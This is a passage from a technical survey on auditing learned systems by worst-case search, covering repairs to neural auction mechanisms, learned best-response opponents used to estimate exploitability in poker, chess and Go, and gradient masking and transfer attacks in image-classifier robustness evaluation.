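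Suppose one item is offered at 0.5 to each of two bidders with uniform values. Both want it on a quarter of profiles. The repair can leave bidder 1's price at 0.5 and raise bidder 2's price above 1 whenever bidder 1 bids above 0.5. The item then sells on three-quarters of profiles, for revenue of 0.375. The repaired auction is truthful and never sells the item twice, but it earns less than the 0.417 of the best truthful auction.

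The repair must also work between grid points. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how quickly the network's menus can change as bids change. If this limit ensures that no option's utility changes by more than $\varepsilon$ between a bid and its nearest grid point, a safety margin of $2\varepsilon$ at the grid points is enough. The available option can lose at most $\varepsilon$ and the unavailable one can gain at most $\varepsilon$, so the bidder's preference never reverses. A network whose menus can change faster needs a finer grid or larger price changes.

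This part of the method would be very slow without shortcuts. In the 2×2 auction, the programs would have contained an average of 548,866 binary variables. Using a finer grid only where the menus change quickly, and keeping the original choices at most of the grid points, cut that average to 28 and the running time by over 99.99%. Wang and colleagues report results for auctions with up to eight bidders and up to ten items. GemNet handles additive valuations and bidders who want only one item, but not general preferences over bundles.

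GemNet earned more than the affine maximisers in every auction compared, and slightly less than RegretNet. Requiring truthfulness may not really have lowered revenue, since RegretNet's revenue figures assume honest bids.

For single-item auctions, Guo and colleagues developed a similar repair that needs no grid. Suppose that under their network a bidder wins with bids between 0.4 and 0.5, loses between 0.5 and 0.6, and wins again above 0.6. The repair raises her price to 0.6, so she wins only with bids above 0.6. If a network fails verification, the auctioneer must solve up to $n$ small integer programs for the provisional winner after the bids arrive. The method also extends to several identical units if each bidder wants only one.

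A mistake in GemNet's repair could lead two bidders to choose the same item, but the auctioneer could see this from the bids alone. A missed misreport in RegretNet is harder to notice, because the auctioneer never sees the bidders' true valuations.

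## Learned opponents as tests of game-playing agents and classifiers

Measuring the robustness of a poker program, Go program or image classifier requires searching for the worst case, as it does for a learned auction. A poker program is robust if no opponent can win much from it, and a classifier is robust if no small change to an image causes a misclassification.

### Best responses and exploitability

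In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy gives the probability of each move in every situation a player can face, using only what that player can see. A best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that wins the most against it on average. For a pair of strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, with $u$ as player 1's average payoff, exploitability is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} u(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u(\pi_1, \pi_2')\Big]$$

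Exploitability is what a perfect opponent would win per game, playing each seat half the time. NashConv is twice that, the sum of what the two players could gain by changing strategy. Both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 per game, and no strategy does better, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. A learned opponent that plays paper only 60% of the time, and the other moves 20% each, averages 0.10 per game, so a tester who relied on it would underestimate the exploitability by more than half.

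In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays each move with probability one third has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. Exploitability and results against ordinary opponents therefore measure different things.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game, which is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$.

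### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

For games of that size, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replace the exact best response with a learned one. Once they freeze the agent under test, it behaves like a fixed part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an opponent to beat it. Their method works as follows:

1. Put the frozen agent in one seat and the learning opponent in the other.
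2. Before each of the opponent's moves, use the agent's known strategy and its earlier moves to work out how likely each possible hidden hand is.
3. Draw hands from that distribution and use tree search to explore how the game could continue. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the result.
4. Choose a move according to how often the search visited each option.
5. Train the network to predict the search's choices and the final result of the game.
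6. After training, measure the opponent's average winnings in each seat and add them up to estimate NashConv.

The opponent never sees the agent's hidden cards, because a real opponent couldn't. It needs the agent's move probabilities but not its gradients. Since it plays by the rules, its true average winnings can't exceed those of a best response, so the estimate is a lower bound on a best response's average winnings, apart from luck in the sampled games.

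Timbers and colleagues checked the method against a known exact answer in Leduc poker, a tiny poker game that researchers often use for such checks. They trained an agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Game | Frozen agent | Exact NashConv | Learned opponent | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random moves | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
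| Leduc poker | Random moves | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Limit hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Limit hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| Limit hold'em | Random moves | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

The learned opponent did worst against one of the simplest strategies, always calling. A finder's results against one agent are therefore a poor guide to its results against another.

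The A2C agents were slightly more exploitable than random play, but an ordinary match didn't show the full extent of this. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium program won 0.72 per game from the A2C agent, while a best response would have won 2.39, averaged over the two seats. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing, but it isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

Learning an opponent makes sense only when an exact best response is impossible to compute. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds, while learning one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long.

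### A cheap opponent for poker

The program that finds deviations doesn't have to be a learned model. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, had already tested poker programs with local best response, an opponent that looks only one move ahead. It works out how likely each hidden hand is and assumes that after its own move both players will check or call until the end.

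Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the chips needed to call and $a$ the size of a raise. If the program folds with probability $f$, and local best response wins with probability $w$ when the program stays in, the raise is worth

$$f P + (1-f)\big[w(P + a) - (1-w)(c + a)\big]$$

Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and the program would fold half its possible hands to a bet of 10. Local best response would beat half of the hands that would fold and 30% of those that would stay in. Checking is worth 4, because it wins the pot 40% of the time. Betting is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,(0.3 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 10) = 4.5$, so local best response bets.

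Lisý and Bowling used this opponent on entrants to the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Those programs solved a simplified version of no-limit hold'em that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. In 2016, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

Local best response won several big blinds per hand from the programs it faced, including those in second and third place. Programs that looked almost equally good in matches could therefore lose far more to the right opponent than the 0.75 big blinds per hand they would lose by always folding. Most of this weakness came from grouping hands rather than from limiting bet sizes.

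Local best response can also win much less than the best possible strategy. Against a program that always calls, the best plan is to wait for all the cards and then go all in when more likely to win than lose. If each player starts with 200 big blinds, this means betting 200 on half the hands and winning three-quarters of those bets, for an average gain of about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 because it went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, when later cards could still change the result. When Lisý and Bowling allowed it to bet only in the last two of the four rounds, it won 49.

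A true best response can't do worse when it has more options, since it can ignore the extra ones. So if a finder wins more with fewer options, it had not found a best response with the full set. Timbers and colleagues point out another case in the same paper, where local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

Local best response and the learned opponent also have different weaknesses. In limit hold'em, local best response found 99% of NashConv for the program that always calls, because its assumption about future play is exactly right for that program. The learned opponent found 69%. Against random moves, local best response found 65% and the learned opponent found 99%. (The text of the paper calls this game no-limit, but the exact values fit limit poker.) An auditor who ran both and kept the larger result would have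 found at least 99% in all three hold'em tests.

### Exploits against chess and Go programs

Timbers and colleagues also tested their own versions of AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. In chess, the learned opponent beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates but found no exploit against versions with 100,000 or more. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of signal, because an opponent that starts out playing randomly and never wins gets no information about how to improve.

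The learned opponent's failure to find an exploit against the later versions of the chess agent is weak evidence that they were robust. The agent could beat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, at level 5 but not at higher levels. If Stockfish won at those levels, the agent could be beaten in a way that the learned opponent had missed.

The AlphaZero agent's network won every game of Go against two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go, even without searching ahead. The learned opponent still found a highly effective exploit. Giving AlphaZero more search before each move delayed the discovery but didn't prevent it.

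The opponent exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass instead of placing a stone. It waited until the board was almost full and then passed. AlphaZero predicted a win and passed too, but lost on the final score. In one position, its network rated a win as certain, but further search lowered the estimated chance to 0.23. By then, so much of the search had already gone to passing that AlphaZero passed anyway.

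Before counting the score, human players would have removed the enemy stones that AlphaZero had effectively captured, and AlphaZero would have won. Most Go software skips that step. Exploitability depends on the exact payoffs used in the test, just as an auction's measured regret depends on which bids the search allows.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Later versions of their attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The opponents didn't play Go well in general. They led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick that human experts could learn and use themselves.

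Follow-up work in 2024 tried to harden KataGo-style programs by training them on hand-built examples of the trick, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

An old attack tried on a hardened program is a deviation that wasn't found against that program, so it can fail simply because it doesn't transfer. An opponent trained against the hardened program avoids this problem, but it can still be too weak, as the chess result shows.

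### Learned opponents as a training signal

Learned opponents can also help train better strategies. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, study games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as an amount of money. If the players use strategies $x$ and consider switching to strategies $y$, their total gain is

$$\phi(x, y) = \sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big]$$

Each player's gain is calculated as if the others don't switch. NashConv is the largest value of $\phi$ over all $y$, so finding an equilibrium means choosing $x$ to minimize it.

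Adjusting $y$ to raise $\phi$ while adjusting $x$ to lower it can make the two cycle instead of converging. Suppose player 1 chooses a number $a$, player 2 chooses a number $b$, and player 2 pays player 1 the product $ab$. The equilibrium is for both to choose zero. When $a$ is positive, player 2 wants $b$ to be as low as possible, and when $a$ is negative, she wants it as high as possible. When $a$ changes sign, a stored response therefore has to move from one extreme to the other, and $a$ keeps changing in the meantime.

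Martin and Sandholm propose two solutions. In one, they train a network that takes the current strategies as input and outputs a response, so the response can flip as soon as $a$ changes sign. When the strategies are neural networks, its input is their weights.

The other solution keeps ten candidate responses for each player and trains the strategies against whichever is currently best. It also trains every candidate, because the rest might never become useful if only the best one improved. Each candidate's training weight is proportional to its rank, so the best gets ten times the weight of the worst.

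The two new methods were compared with earlier ones over 64 trials per game. Both new methods converged in three-player matching pennies and in Shapley's game, a three-move game known for making learning methods cycle, while all the earlier ones diverged.

ALGnet's misreporter takes only the valuations as input, so it needs retraining whenever the auction network changes. A response network that takes the strategies as input can in principle adjust to changes in them immediately. As with ALGnet, the response network's own results are a poor final audit. Training a new opponent against the frozen final strategies would give a more independent check.

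### Exploitability estimates in larger games

For years, researchers could compare learned opponents with exact values only in small games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) lists the games that earlier papers used for exact results. Leduc poker, the most common, has 936 distinct situations in which a player may have to act, and the largest game listed has 24,576. The paper's own software handles five games with between 6 million and 27 million such situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. One exact calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

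They used it to compare seven training algorithms over about 7,000 runs. Simple general-purpose algorithms did at least as well as methods designed for games. One of the specialised methods, PSRO, builds its strategy from a collection of learned best responses. In two of the five games, at least half the settings they tried for PSRO produced the maximum exploitability of 1, which means a perfect opponent would win every game from either seat.

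Head-to-head matches ranked the seven algorithms much as exploitability did. Ordinary matches can therefore be informative, but they don't show how large the remaining weaknesses are.

Larger games still need learned opponents. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains ten opponents for each seat, measures each one over 100,000 games, and adds the best results from the two seats. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, this gave an average NashConv estimate of 0.356 for agents trained with the RNaD algorithm and 0.168 for agents that also practised in a learned simulation of the game. Matches between the two kinds of agent showed no difference.

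Sampling noise is unlikely to explain that gap. If each game's score is between -1 and 1, the standard error over 100,000 games is at most about 0.003. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten equally good opponents would then add about 0.005 per seat by chance.

Holeček and Lisý stress that their estimates are comparable only between agents that face the same search budget. Even with equal budgets, the comparison assumes that the search misses a similar amount for each agent, and this assumption failed badly for RegretFormer. Running the ten-opponent search on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the hidden-move version for which Holeček and Lisý also computed exact values, would be one way to check it. If the search found very different shares of NashConv for different agents there, its rankings in Goofspiel would be less trustworthy.

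Opponents trained by the same algorithm may all miss the same weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces that risk by using three kinds of opponent, two trained with different reinforcement-learning algorithms and one that looks a single step ahead. It reports the highest of the three results as a lower bound.

Learned opponents may win less from newer versions of an agent because the agent has become less exploitable or because its remaining mistakes are harder to learn to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), learned opponents won about 1.0 unit per round from an early version of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, and about 0.25 from more advanced versions. The paper notes that a better opponent could win more.

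A large win by a learned opponent can be taken at face value. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned opponent won 94% of games, whichever side it played, against agents trained by league training. This method has an agent practise against a population of rivals and is meant to prevent this kind of exploitation.

Positive controls can support a low estimate in games too. In the takeover auction, the trained bidders' exploitability was zero when measured with Naboulsi's learned opponent. It was 0.071 for a naive bidder that ignores what winning reveals about the target's value, and 0.999 for random bids. Doubling the opponent's training and enlarging its network left both figures unchanged. These results make it unlikely that the opponent is completely broken, but it may still miss mistakes subtler than the naive bidder's. The chess opponent had a similar control, since it succeeded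 against an early AlphaZero and failed against later ones.

Combining several opponents takes more care in games than in auctions. An auction auditor can keep the best misreport on every profile, because regret assumes that the bidder knows the other bids. Suppose a program plays matching pennies by showing heads or tails with equal probability. An opponent who always guesses heads or always guesses tails breaks even on average. Picking the better of these two opponents after each game would give a perfect record, although the program's exploitability is zero. The tester therefore has to choose one opponent for the whole test, or a rule for switching that uses only what a player can see.

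### Gradient masking in classifiers

For an image classifier, the deviation is a small change to the input. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the search looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss the most, while no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x + \delta), y\big)$$

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst allowed change. The search for that change usually uses gradient ascent, as does the search for misreports. In practice, a correctly labelled image counts as safe if the search fails to change its label, so a weak search makes the measured robust accuracy too high.

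Gradient masking occurs when a classifier's gradients give the search little useful information even though harmful changes exist. Rescaling the classifier's scores can cause it. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct class a score 1.2 higher than the wrong one, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 77% and 23%. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change which class scores higher for any image, so any altered image that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

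The correct class now leads by 120, and the wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. That is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then exactly zero, so the search never moves. The classifier now passes the test on this image without being any more robust.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in classifiers trained on images from ballots. The classifiers often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and in two of the networks the search encountered gradients equal to zero. The paper traces the problem to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and shows that a different loss function can avoid it.

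On a third network, the search didn't become steadily more successful as the allowed change grew. Every change that satisfies a small limit also satisfies a larger one, so a perfect search can't do worse under a larger limit. As when local best response was given extra bet sizes, this pattern suggests that the search is failing.

Gradient masking made many early evaluations misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on such lessons for general advice, including testing with random changes, attacks that don't use gradients, and inputs found on a substitute model.

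### Inputs found on a substitute model

The substitute-model check is the classifier version of the cross-misreport test, with altered images in place of misreports.

Suppose a direct search fools a classifier on 30% of test images, and images altered against a substitute model fool it on 45%. The classifier's robust accuracy is then at most 55%, not the 70% estimated from the direct search alone, and at most 25% if the two methods succeed on entirely different images. The auditor can combine the attacks image by image here because an attacker sees each image before altering it.

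Recent papers use this check to argue that their gradients are informative. *HALO* (2025) presents a system for recognising inputs unlike its training data, and swaps altered inputs between that system and a rival, ATD. It also runs Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and increases the number of steps in its direct search until the results level off at around 40.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an object detector. Images altered using other models had almost no effect on the detector, while direct attacks had a strong one. The paper concludes that gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since masking would normally produce the opposite pattern. The success of the direct attacks is the more convincing evidence, because it shows that the detector's gradients are useful for finding attacks. The paper leaves a full run of AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary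 attacks, to future work.

An auditor learns much less when the borrowed images fail. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites experiments in which altered images found on ordinary networks didn't transfer to networks trained to resist such changes. Images found on a substitute with ordinary training could therefore fail against a defended classifier whether or not it masks its gradients.

Choosing a substitute may be even harder for auctions, because auction networks have no known correct auction to copy, whereas classifiers trained on the same images learn to give the same labels. Two auction networks trained for the same bidders can reach similar revenue with quite different allocations and prices, so misreports that work against one may not work against the other.
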